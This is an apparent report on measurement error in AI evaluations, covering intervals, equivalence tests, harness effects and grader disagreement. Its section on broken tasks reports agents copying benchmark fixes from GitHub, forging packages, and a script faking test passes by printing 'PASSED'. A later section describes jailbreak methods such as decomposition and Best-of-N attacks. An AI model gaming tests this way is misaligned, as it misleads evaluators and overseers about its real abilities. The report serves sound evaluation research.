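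Collecting more data can make confidence intervals less reliable when they are based on a single judge and prompt. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) took 4,676 comparisons between pairs of model answers and had three judges score each one with five prompts. Messing then calculated ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt at a time, and checked how often they contained the average over all the judges and prompts. With 100 comparisons the intervals had reasonable coverage, but with 2,000 they contained that average only 78% of the time. As the sample grew, each interval narrowed around the result for its own judge and prompt, which usually differed a little from the overall average.

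Some published error bars don't even account for the choice of questions. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, bases its intervals on reruns of the same tasks. For 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, those intervals don't overlap. When Messing included the variation between tasks and the variation in how well each harness suits each model (a standard deviation of 3.5 points), the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

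### Showing that two evaluators agree

Suppose two evaluators each run the same model on 100 tasks, and one counts 50 solved and the other 44. If they drew their tasks separately, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the gap isn't statistically significant. This doesn't show that their results agree. The 90% interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +18 points, so 100 tasks each are too few to rule out a large disagreement.

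To show agreement, evaluators need an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. Then they run two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that the true difference is at or above the margin, and one against a difference at least as large in the other direction. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the evaluators may claim agreement within the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin in both directions.

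With a margin of 2 points, Singapore's corrected arithmetic score agrees with the American one. The difference is −0.2 points, and its 90% interval (−1.4 to +1.0) lies within the margin. The British score doesn't pass, because its interval (−2.9 to −0.3) extends beyond the margin. These results are only illustrations, since the teams hadn't set a margin in advance and Singapore had already corrected its software after comparing notes.

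A difference can be statistically significant and still be small enough to count as agreement. The 90% interval for the 0.8-point effect in Gringras's study ran from −1.19 to −0.30, which excludes zero but lies well inside the 2-point margin that Gringras had registered beforehand. But an average can hide disagreement. The same harness lowered scores by 5.2 points on the part of the test that measured whether models refuse the right requests. Evaluators who want to claim agreement should therefore test each part of an evaluation that matters to the decision, as well as the total.

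The number of questions needed depends on how often the two runs disagree. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for paired results:

n = (2.49 × √d / m)²

where d is the share of questions on which one run is right and the other wrong, and m is the margin. Singh used it to ask when a compressed model performs as well as the original. On GSM8K the typical disagreement was 7.7%, which gives 1,184 questions for a 2-point margin. Halving the margin would require four times as many.

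Even that many questions is too few. Singh intends the formula to give an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero, but it gives only 60%, because the estimate has to stay clear of both ends of the margin. For an 80% chance, the factor should be 2.93, which requires about 1,640 questions, more than GSM8K has. Two evaluators of one model may disagree more or less often than a model and its compressed copy, so they would need to measure their own d.

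Safety tests are often much smaller. If two evaluators each try 40 hacking tasks once and their outcomes differ on four, they could reasonably expect to show, at best, that their success rates agree to within about 15 percentage points. Repeating each task would help if the disagreements came from luck in individual runs, but not if they came from differences between their setups.

### Models with several levels

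The methods so far compare two totals or two lists of answers. A hierarchical model uses all the individual results at once and accounts for how they are grouped. Runs are grouped by question, questions by subject area, and so on, and an evaluator effect could be added as another level. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting such models. The software is Bayesian, so the analyst states in advance which values are plausible, and it updates these assumptions with the data.

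The main advantage of hierarchical models is partial pooling, which moves each group's estimate towards the average of all the groups, especially if the group has little data. Suppose evaluators' scores on a test average 50%, and their true averages have a standard deviation of 4 points. If a new evaluator reports 60% with a standard error of 4 points, the best estimate of its true average is 55%, halfway between its score and the overall average. If the standard error were only 1 point, the estimate would be 59.4%. Luettgau and colleagues recommend these models for agent tests, where a single attempt can be expensive and each group may have fewer than 20 results.

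Their rule for equivalence is less convincing. They treat two results as equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose one evaluator's interval is 45 to 55% and another's, after only a few runs, is 30 to 70%. These results count as equivalent, although the second evaluator's true average could easily be 65%. An evaluator could therefore pass by doing less testing. Deciding in advance the largest difference that counts as equivalent avoids this problem. A Bayesian analyst can use such a margin too, by calculating the probability that the difference lies inside it.

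Generalizability theory comes from educational testing, where a candidate's grade shouldn't depend on who marked the work. It divides the variance in scores among the factors in a test and their interactions. An examiner who is equally harsh on everyone lowers all the grades without changing the ranking, but one who dislikes a particular candidate's style can change it. AI evaluators can be biased in both ways, so a constant offset could push a model over a safety threshold, and an interaction between evaluator and model could make the wrong model look safest.

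Anand applied the theory to benchmarks that a language-model judge scores. As the number of questions grows, the reliability of a ranking from one judge approaches

σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_sj²)

where σ_s² is the real variation between models and σ_sj² is the variation from judges favouring particular models. The number of questions doesn't appear, so no amount of extra questions can raise this ceiling. On questions from MT-Bench, a popular benchmark for chat models, the ceiling with current judges was 0.798 out of 1 when each answer got its own mark. When the judges instead compared two answers side by side, a far smaller share of the variation came from the judges' favourites, and the ceiling rose to 0.986. An evaluator can therefore gain more by changing the procedure than by adding questions.

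The theory also lets evaluators use a small pilot to predict how precise a larger design would be. For 141 items from a safety benchmark, Messing projected that going from one prompt and one judge to three of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduce the error by only another 5%.

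### How many evaluators?

An evaluator effect can't be estimated from one evaluator, because its offset can't be separated from the true score. The minimum is two evaluators with two full runs each, since with one run each their offsets can't be separated from ordinary variation between runs. The evaluators also need enough questions. On 100 questions with one run, chance can give a score a standard deviation of up to 5 points, enough to hide an evaluator effect of 2 points. Reducing that maximum to 2 points takes about 625 questions.

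Comparing two evaluators can show that their setups differ, but it gives very little information about how much evaluators differ in general. The usual estimate of the evaluator variance, σ_L², is the variance of the evaluators' average scores minus the part due to run noise. With few evaluators, this estimate is so unstable that it can be negative. Takeshita and colleagues give a formula for its standard error. The table applies that formula to a study in which the estimated evaluator and run variances are equal, and gives the standard error as a percentage of the estimated evaluator variance.

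| Evaluators | 5 runs each | 50 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85% | 72% |
| 5 | 70% | 59% |
| 10 | 51% | 43% |
| 50 | 24% | 20% |

Ten evaluators with five runs each give a better estimate than three evaluators with 50 runs each, using a third of the runs. Gringras's study had a similar problem because its analysis included only five models. The estimated reliability of a combined safety score was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879.

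The pilot's three SQuAD2.0 scores have a standard deviation of 4.7 points. If the three institutes were a random sample of competent evaluators and their scores followed a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation would run from about 2.5 to 30 points. At the low end, two new evaluators would usually score within 7 points of each other, and at the high end they could differ by almost any amount. A hierarchical model can narrow this range, but with three evaluators much of the narrowing would come from the analyst's prior assumptions. In each joint exercise, only two or three institutions ran the same test separately, so none of the exercises can give a useful estimate of how far apart the next two evaluators will be.

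## How much does the harness change the measured result?

Because there are so few evaluators to compare, one team can learn more by running the same test through several harnesses. The models, questions and people stay the same, so any difference beyond chance comes from the setup. In several such experiments published in 2026, the effects ranged from under 1 point to more than 80. Most of the largest effects came from software that cut the model off or misread its answer.

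### Six models in four setups

Gringras ran one of the largest of these experiments, on safety questions. Six models from six developers each answered 2,617 questions in four setups, which gave 62,808 answers. Three of the four tests were multiple-choice. They test for social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and sycophancy, or agreeing with users to please them (a set of opinion questions). The fourth tests whether a model refuses harmful requests but still answers harmless ones that sound dangerous, and a judge scored those answers. Gringras removed signs of the harness from the answers before the judge saw them. Before collecting the data, Gringras also registered the hypotheses and how small a difference would count as equivalence.

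In the direct setup, the model got only the question. The ReAct setup added a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad. In the multi-agent setup, a second copy of the model criticised the first copy's answer, and the first copy could revise it once. In the map-reduce setup, the model split the question into sub-questions, a separate call to the model answered each one, and a final call combined the results.

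The models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time in the direct setup, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% in the multi-agent setup. Both differences from the direct setup are within the 2-point margin. With map-reduce, the rate was 68.6%, which is 7.3 points lower than in the direct setup, or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

These percentages exclude 2,696 answers, mostly because of a serving fault. Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced all 2,000 sycophancy answers recorded for Gemini 3 Pro, an error nobody could have spotted from the scores, so Gringras discarded those answers.

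The effect also varied widely between models, which the average drop does not show. Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 each lost about 15 points under map-reduce, while Llama 4 and Gemini 3 Pro gained slightly. On sycophancy, the average changed by only 0.4 points, but Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8. An evaluator who had checked the harness on one model would have learned little about its effect on another.

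### Where the answer options went

A model normally receives a multiple-choice question with its answer options. When the model wrote its own sub-questions for map-reduce, it nearly always left the options out. Gringras recorded 150 map-reduce runs and found visible options in 75 of the original questions but only 8 of the 423 sub-questions. The final call still received the full question, along with several answers from calls that didn't include the options.

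DeepSeek's rate of biased choices on ambiguous BBQ questions rose from 2.7% to 28.9% under map-reduce. This could happen if a model call receives a question without its answer options. For example, suppose a BBQ question describes a grandfather and a grandson outside a phone shop and asks which of them was bad with technology. The passage doesn't say, and one of the options is "cannot be determined". A call that receives only "Who was bad with technology?" doesn't have that option and may well name the grandfather.

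Gringras then attached the options to every sub-question and reran 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA on five models. The table gives the number of safe answers out of 200.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
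| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Opus 4.6 recovered 91% of its loss, GPT-5.2 recovered 40%, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. The March 2026 version of the paper used results like these to estimate how much of the drop came from the lost format and how much from a real loss of safety. A later revision abandons that estimate because the new prompts also told the model to consider the options, so the experiment changed two things at once.

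A separate experiment measured the effect of the answer options without splitting up the question. Five models answered 220 questions with and without the options. Removing the options raised the share of good answers by 19.6 points on sycophancy, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 4.8 on BBQ, and lowered it by 9.2 on a general knowledge test. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model with the options (57.1% good answers, against 42.1% for Opus 4.6), but Opus 4.6 was the least sycophantic without them (75.0%, against 60.0% for GPT-5.2). A fixed rule marked the multiple-choice answers and a judge marked the others, so the difference in marking may account for some of these shifts.

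In the same experiment, Gringras also ran a version of map-reduce in which every call got the full question. With the options, the models gave 772 good answers out of 1,100 in both this version and the direct setup. Without the options, they gave 837 in this version and 843 in the direct setup. Scores on some individual tests moved by a few points in opposite directions, but on average, splitting the work across several calls made hardly any difference.

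The drop under map-reduce is therefore better evidence about the measurement than about the models. The answer key applies only if the model chose from the options. If most of the calls don't include them, the harness has changed the test, and the evaluator is reporting the result under the original test's name. Some of the drop may still be a real loss of safety, since Llama 4 recovered none of it and GPT-5.2 less than half. A company that deployed this harness would also get the worse answers, whatever their cause.

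The wording of the harness's instructions can also change the result. In another of Gringras's experiments, each model went through the same four calls, and only the wording of the instructions between them changed. Mild wording moved BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points. A forceful instruction to check for bias lowered it in all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points. With that instruction, the models more often answered that the passage didn't contain enough information to answer the question when it did.

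### Settings that reverse a ranking

*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested whether ordinary settings can change which of two models appears safer. It ran three small open models on five benchmarks and varied the prompt template, the randomness of the output, the number of worked examples and how the software read the answers. On four of the benchmarks, this gave 48 combinations, all drawn from published benchmarks, common software or earlier research.

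The paper's central proposition starts by counting, for any two models, the combinations of settings in which each one scores higher, and dividing the smaller count by the total. If the result is zero, no choice of settings from the set can turn a win for one model into a win for the other, though it might produce a tie. If the result is above zero, two evaluators could each choose defensible settings and publish opposite rankings. The proposition is nearly true by definition, but it gives evaluators a figure they can publish next to a ranking.

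On TruthfulQA, the least stable pair of models split almost evenly, with 47.9% of combinations going against the majority. On XSTest, which tests whether models refuse too often, all six possible orders of the three models appeared. These figures make rankings look somewhat less stable than they are, because a lead of one question out of 295 counts as a win, so two models that are about equally safe will often swap places. Part of the instability on TruthfulQA came from mixing two ways of getting an answer. The order never changed when the software compared the probabilities that the model gave to each option, but up to 36.1% of combinations went against the majority when the model wrote out its answer.

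Li and colleagues also ran one model through three popular evaluation packages with nominally the same settings. Its scores differed by 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ. One package compared the probabilities of whole answers, another compared those of the letters A to D, and each drew its own sample of 300 questions. Two evaluators could both report running TruthfulQA with no worked examples and no randomness, yet have given the model quite different tests.

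*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) found even larger effects in cybersecurity, auditing eight benchmarks, with 48,662 questions, on ten models. One benchmark's official settings cut off the model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 put a line break in its reasoning before it reached an answer, so its answers were blank. Its score rose by 85.9 points once it could finish. Another benchmark allowed five tokens per answer, but the company hosting GPT-5.4 accepted no limit below 16 and rejected every request. The software then searched the error messages for answer letters and gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

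A third benchmark left unreadable answers out of the total. Gemma-4 gave readable answers to only two of 1,000 questions. Both were correct, so it scored 100%. If the other 998 had counted as wrong, it would have scored 0.2%. Neither figure is a useful measure of skill. With a setup that could read its answers, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%.

The extreme cases each affected one model or a few. Changing the rule for extracting answers moved one model's score by 79.7 points, but the median change among the affected models was 1.3. Small changes can still reorder a ranking. When Berriche and colleagues reran everything with one consistent setup, nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. On a set of 100 security questions, all four models built specially for cybersecurity fell by three to seven places, and the old and new rankings were negatively correlated. The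 new ranking isn't definitive, since it depends on a judge's reading of the answers. But a buyer who had picked a specialist model from the old ranking might have chosen one that ranked well because it was compatible with the test software.

### Harnesses for coding agents

Agents rely heavily on the harness, so it may have larger effects on their scores. Epoch AI reports that changing the harness on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. It considers the harness the biggest single influence on such scores. By contrast, on a science quiz of 198 questions, a model's average ranged from 74% to 80% when the prompt and the amount of randomness were changed, which is within the range of chance.

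Other comparisons found a smaller effect. METR usually runs models in two simple harnesses of its own, and readers had suspected that commercial products would do better. METR (2026) measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and of GPT-5 in Codex, the coding agents that the models' developers sell. METR resampled the results many times, and Claude Code beat its harness in 50.7% of the samples, about as often as not, while Codex did so in 14.5%. Both products normally work with a person who checks in, and without one, GPT-5 often ended its work in Codex by offering to do more if the user wanted.

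METR's staff also read transcripts from tasks where the commercial products had done much worse, and found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers for containing spaces or line breaks. They rescored those runs. The check was sensible but one-sided, because a similar fault that lowered the scores of METR's own harnesses could have gone unnoticed.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three open models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks. The gap between the best and worst harness was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, the weakest of the three. The two stronger models solved about 96% of the tasks in any harness, so the choice of harness could make little difference to their scores. Epoch AI also found that weaker models depend more on the harness, perhaps because a strong model can work around a missing tool.

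In the same study, the harness accounted for only 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, against 32% for the task. But a small share of the variation can still include a difference that matters for safety. If a model solves 50% of tasks with one harness and 60% with another, the harness accounts for 1% of the variation in individual outcomes, yet those 10 points could decide whether the model crosses a safety threshold.

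Two harnesses with similar success rates may differ greatly in cost. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) ran two models in three open-source harnesses on the same 50 command-line tasks.

| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus, solved | Qwen 3.6 Plus, tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5, solved | MiniMax M2.5, tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
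| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

The success rates differ by 0 to 8 percentage points, and with 50 tasks even the 8-point gap could be chance. The token counts differ by a factor of about 40. Part of that difference may come from how tokens were counted, which Vats and Golev list as a possible cause. The Goose figure for Qwen works out to about 750 tokens per turn, surprisingly few for an agent that normally rereads its earlier work on every turn. The harnesses also failed in different ways. Goose tended to stop when it was stuck, OpenHands-SDK more often submitted a wrong solution, and OpenCode more often ran out of time.

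A harness effect of a few points is hard to establish from one run of each task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Variation of that size could produce most of the smaller gaps above.

### Token budgets and compaction

If an agent can run without a limit, a harness that wastes tokens only adds to the cost of the run. Under a fixed token budget, it also leaves the agent with fewer steps, which can lower the score on a long task such as breaking into a network.

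A language model has no memory between calls, so a simple harness sends it the entire history of the task at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, the first step uses 2,000 tokens, the hundredth uses 200,000, and N steps use 1,000 × N × (N + 1) in total. A budget of 10 million tokens allows 99 steps, and 100 million allows 315. Ten times the budget therefore allows only about three times as many steps, and by the end the history is 630,000 tokens long, more than many models can process at once.

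Compaction deals with both problems. When the history gets long, the harness replaces the older parts with a summary. If this keeps the history below 100,000 tokens, a budget of 100 million tokens allows more than 1,000 steps. But the summary has to preserve whatever the agent will need. If an agent finds a password at step 40 and a summary at step 60 omits it, the agent may never get into the next machine.

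This helps explain why GPT-5.5 did better with compaction on the simulated networks OpenAI described, and why performance in the UK government test kept rising as the token budget increased.

More tokens don't always help. When METR raised the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, the preliminary time horizon barely changed. In the institutes' third joint exercise, doubling the budget barely helped one weak model. A larger budget helps if the agent is still making progress when it runs out of tokens. METR checked for this by plotting the score against the number of tokens used.

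OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of a success. If an attack costs $50 per attempt and works 5% of the time, an attacker who can keep trying pays an average of $1,000 per success. A criminal might consider that cheap, even though a 5% success rate sounds reassuring.

OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run its models in Codex at least once. METR found that GPT-5 did no better in Codex than in METR's own harness, which suggests that a Codex run should be treated only as a minimum. How the evaluator connects to the model can also affect the result. Epoch AI cites a report by the developer MiniMax that its model scored 23 points higher on a customer service test through the company's own interface than through the standard one that most hosts offer.

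### Computers, networks and broken tasks

Two evaluators using the same harness may still give the agent different amounts of computing resources. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six resource allocations, and *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a 6-point gap between the scores with the most and the least resources. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, and it exceeds the usual gap between the top models on a leaderboard.

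ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), a summary of the study, explains that the extra resources, up to about three times the specified amount, mainly prevented crashes unrelated to the agent's ability. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, while the score rose by no more than chance would explain. Beyond that point, the agents began to solve tasks they couldn't solve before. Extra memory, for instance, lets an agent run programs that need a lot of it.

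Faults in the tasks themselves can lower scores for every evaluator who uses them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken. Dan and colleagues fixed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks to produce the repaired version. In one task, the agent had to list the applications on a computer, and a hidden test required the name "Sample" where the instructions led agents to write "Sample.app". No agent had passed until the engineers corrected the instructions, after which all five systems they tried solved it. In another 44 runs, the agent had edited a file that the grading software also needed to change, so the software couldn't install its tests and marked the solution as a failure.

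Other faults raise scores. The tasks in SWE-Bench Pro come from public projects, so the official solutions are online. During the repair work, a leading model copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it had apparently solved, and only 237 of those successes remained once GitHub was blocked. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, reports that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on the benchmark came from retrieving the fix. Cutting off access to the internet and each project's later history lowered that model's score from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model from 74.7% to 54.0%.

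An agent without internet access may still interfere with the computer that grades it. In the original benchmark, the tests ran on the machine the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues showed that a script could get full marks without changing the code, by replacing the Python program with one that printed "PASSED". In a milder case, some real agents that couldn't download a software package forged one outside the solution they were supposed to submit, and their work passed. The repaired benchmark copies only the submitted changes to a clean machine and tests them there, where these forgeries failed.

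In a test of dangerous capabilities, a missing file makes a model look safer than it is, while an exposed solution makes it look more dangerous and may lead the developer to add safeguards against a skill the model doesn't have.

### Defects and choices

A feature of a setup is a defect if the designers would want to correct it whatever they were trying to measure. It is a choice if competent evaluators could reasonably do it differently because they want to answer different questions. Most parts of a setup can contain either a defect or a choice.

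| Part of the setup | Defects, which a conformance test should catch | Choices, which it should record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Answer options get lost between calls | Multiple-choice or open questions, wording, worked examples |
| Reading the answer | The software rejects a correct answer because of an extra space | Option probabilities or written answers, treatment of unreadable answers |
| Budget | The host rejects the token limit and every request fails | Tokens, attempts, hours, use of compaction |
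| Access to the model | The host supplies a different model or ignores a setting | The developer's interface or another host's |
| Computer | Ordinary steps crash for lack of memory | Extra memory and speed beyond the task's needs |
| Files and network | A required file is missing, or the solution is within reach | Whether the imagined attacker has internet access |

The size of an effect is a poor guide to whether it came from a defect or a defensible choice. The gap of about 22 points between evaluation packages came largely from different but defensible ways of asking the questions. The mismatch Dan and colleagues found between two versions of a program was plainly a defect, but it spoiled only 13 of 5,778 runs.

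Comparing a setup with its specification won't catch a defect in the specification, such as the line-break setting that kept Qwen3.6 from answering. To catch one, a checker needs to try cases with known outcomes. Before releasing the repaired benchmark, Dan and colleagues confirmed that the official solution passed all 642 tasks and that an empty submission failed them all. This tests the grading but not the path to the model, where the options went missing in Gringras's study. To test the path, the checker has to look at what the model received in each call and count the answers the software couldn't read. That count would have exposed Gemma-4's perfect score as unreliable, since 998 of its 1,000 answers were unreadable.

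Evaluators need to record harness settings more exactly than most do now. Berriche and colleagues looked for nine settings in each of the eight benchmarks, and could not reproduce 44 of the 72 from the documentation alone. The documentation may also be wrong. One benchmark's paper specified random sampling, but its released code always took the model's most likely next token. One model's scores differed by 40 points between the two settings. Evaluators should therefore take the record from the code and logs of the actual run.

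## How often do graders disagree, and does it change the conclusion?

Two evaluators can use the same harness, or even the same transcripts, and still report different results because their graders mark the answers differently. In the institutes' third joint exercise, one judge disagreed with human annotators on about 23% of cases and the other on about 28%. We can't tell from these rates how wrong the final score is, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out, and if real successes are rare, even a small error rate can produce more false successes than real ones.

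### Kinds of grader

The simplest grader is a string match, which looks for fixed text in the output. Many jailbreak studies look for phrases like "I'm sorry" and count any answer without one as a successful attack. This method misses answers that apologise and then comply. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak that never succeeded on any model according to a string match, while another grader put its success rate as high as 43%, even on GPT models.

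A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labeled examples to classify text as harmful or harmless. Meta's Llama Guard is a common choice. Classifiers are cheap to run, but they can fail on text unlike their training examples. In one jailbreak study, the classifier flagged answers that contained only an end-of-text marker. Some classifiers also receive only the last question and answer, so they can miss a harmful request spread over several messages.

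An evaluator using a prompted judge can change the definition of harm by rewriting a paragraph of the marking instructions, but an answer's style can sway the judge as well as its content. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found in 2025 that an apology at the start of an answer could shift judges' preferences by up to 98%.

A rubric scorer gives points on a scale instead of a yes or no. StrongREJECT, for example, scores each answer from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. To report a success rate, the evaluator then has to choose a cut-off, and moving it changes the rate even though the answers are the same.

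Human experts can judge whether a set of instructions would work, but they are slow and expensive, and they bring their own laws and assumptions.

### Measuring a grader's errors

A grader's sensitivity is the share of harmful answers it marks as harmful, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers it marks as harmless. Suppose an expert whose marks everyone accepts finds that an attack succeeded in 100 of 1,000 transcripts, and two graders then mark the same transcripts.

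| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Harmful answers flagged, of 100 | Harmless answers flagged, of 900 | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.90 | 0.85 | 90 | 135 | 22.5% |
| Lenient | 0.80 | 0.97 | 80 | 27 | 10.7% |

The true rate is 10%. The strict grader catches more of the harmful answers but reports more than twice the true rate, because it flags 15% of the harmless answers, which outnumber the harmful ones nine to one. The lenient grader comes close to the true rate partly by luck, because its 20 misses and 27 false alarms nearly cancel out. On a weaker model with a true rate of 50%, the strict grader would be closer, reporting 52.5% compared with the lenient grader's 41.5%.

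Cohen's kappa measures how much more often two graders agree than they would by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The strict grader and the expert agree on 90 harmful and 765 harmless answers, or 85.5% of the total. The expert marks 10% of answers as harmful and the grader 22.5%. If the grader marked 22.5% of answers as harmful at random, the two would still agree 0.1 × 0.225 + 0.9 × 0.775 = 72% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is therefore (0.855 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) = 0.48. The lenient grader's kappa is 0.75. A grader that marked every answer as harmless would agree with the expert 90% of the time, more often than the strict grader does, but its kappa would be 0.

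Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger panels. Seven graders form 21 pairs. If five graders mark an answer harmful and two mark it harmless, 10 pairs agree on harmful and one pair agrees on harmless, so the agreement on that answer is 11/21. The formula uses the average over all answers as the observed agreement and calculates the chance agreement from the panel's overall share of harmful marks.

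### Agreement between judges

In *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), Jeon, Medler and colleagues at the consultancy PwC had seven judges mark about 563,000 answers from 16 models. They wanted to train a cheaper classifier on the majority vote. The judges agreed only a little more often than they would by chance (Fleiss' kappa = 0.232).

Agreement between graders seems to depend more on the marking instructions than on the model that applies them. StrongREJECT and another judge in the panel both ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, yet their kappa was only 0.033. Two judges running on models from different companies reached 0.668. Agreement also varied with the type of attack, and kappa fell to 0.095 for decomposition attacks, in which the attacker splits a harmful request into harmless-looking questions and then asks the model to combine the answers.

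On a separate set of 42,899 answers, Llama Guard 4 marked 3.5% as harmful, while StrongREJECT and the other Claude-based judge each marked 25.1%. Two evaluators could therefore score the same answers and report success rates that differ sevenfold. The set's labels describe the prompts, not the answers, so they can't show which judge was more accurate.

Jeon and colleagues then discarded every answer that between one and four of the seven judges had marked as harmful. This removed 45% of the data and raised kappa to 0.805. The filter would produce most of that rise however good or bad the judges were. If seven judges each marked a random 20% of answers as harmful, their kappa would be 0, and the same filter would raise it to about 0.68. Filtering can be sensible when choosing training data, but an evaluator who reports agreement only on the remaining answers has left out the disputed cases.

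Disagreement also depends on the subject. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges two groups of questions and answers. In one, users wanted advice in regulated fields such as finance, or automated decisions about people. The other covered more obvious harms, such as violence and crime. When the judges decided whether an English answer was safe, Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read much like Fleiss' kappa, was 0.60 for the obvious harms and −0.04 for advice and decisions.

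The figure is negative even though raw agreement is 74%. Most of the judges rated nearly all the advice safe, but Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of it unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. The same pattern gives a negative figure in a simplified case. If five judges rate every answer safe and one rates every answer unsafe, 67% of pairs of judges agree, but Fleiss' kappa is −0.2. The ratings in that case give no information about which answers are worse.

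The judges agreed more on narrower questions. For the obvious harms, alpha was 0.90 when they decided whether the model had refused, but only 0.03 when they decided whether it had been culturally sensitive. The comparison between the two groups isn't entirely fair, because the model that wrote the answers mostly refused the violent and criminal requests, and a plain refusal is easy to mark. Language also affected the marks. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed one English answer as safe but failed its Hindi translation for lacking warnings, although the English answer had none either.

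### Agreement with people

A panel of judges can agree and still be wrong, so an audit also needs human ratings. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human ratings. They attacked four open models with five methods, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and had people rate the answers from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.

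The researchers then tested four judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where a coin flip would be right half the time. On answers to plain harmful requests, HarmBench's own classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of the time for a larger Gemma model. Changing the score above which an answer counts as harmful didn't help. Given one harmful and one harmless answer from Llama, a judge called JailJudge scored the harmful one higher 48 to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

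These figures probably understate how accurate the judges would be in an ordinary test. To save money, the researchers had people grade only the answers that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. That left out most of the plain refusals, which are the easiest answers to judge. It also means the study can't measure how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed.

The study is more informative about how often flagged answers are actually harmful. People rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers as harmful, or 22%, though the paper appears to have swapped the percentages for harmful and harmless answers. If precision, the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful, is 22%, nearly four in five apparent successes are false alarms.

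False alarms inflate an attack's measured success rate most when the attacker can try many times. An attack called Best-of-N makes random changes to the characters in a request, sends up to 10,000 versions, and counts as successful if the judge flags any of the answers. Suppose the model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. With 10,000 tries, the attack would still appear to succeed on about 63% of requests, since 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.63. Schwinn and colleagues corrected the success rates by multiplying each by the judge's precision for that attack. In their main example, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

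They recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request before counting an attack as a success. If precision is 22% and errors are independent, at least one flagged answer would be truly harmful about 70% of the time with five flags and 91% with ten. Errors on the same request are rarely independent, though, so having a person read the flagged answers is safer. Adding judges is less useful, because on several requests the four judges were almost unanimous and still disagreed with the human marks.

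### Correcting the reported rate

An evaluator who knows a grader's error rates can work back to the true success rate. Let t be the true rate, r the reported rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The grader flags a share Se of the harmful answers and a share 1 − Sp of the harmless ones, so

r = Se × t + (1 − Sp) × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives

t = (r + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For the strict grader in the table, the corrected rate is (0.225 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 0.10. For the lenient grader, it is (0.107 − 0.03) / 0.77 = 0.10. The two evaluators would have reported 22.5% and 10.7%, but after the correction both get 10%.

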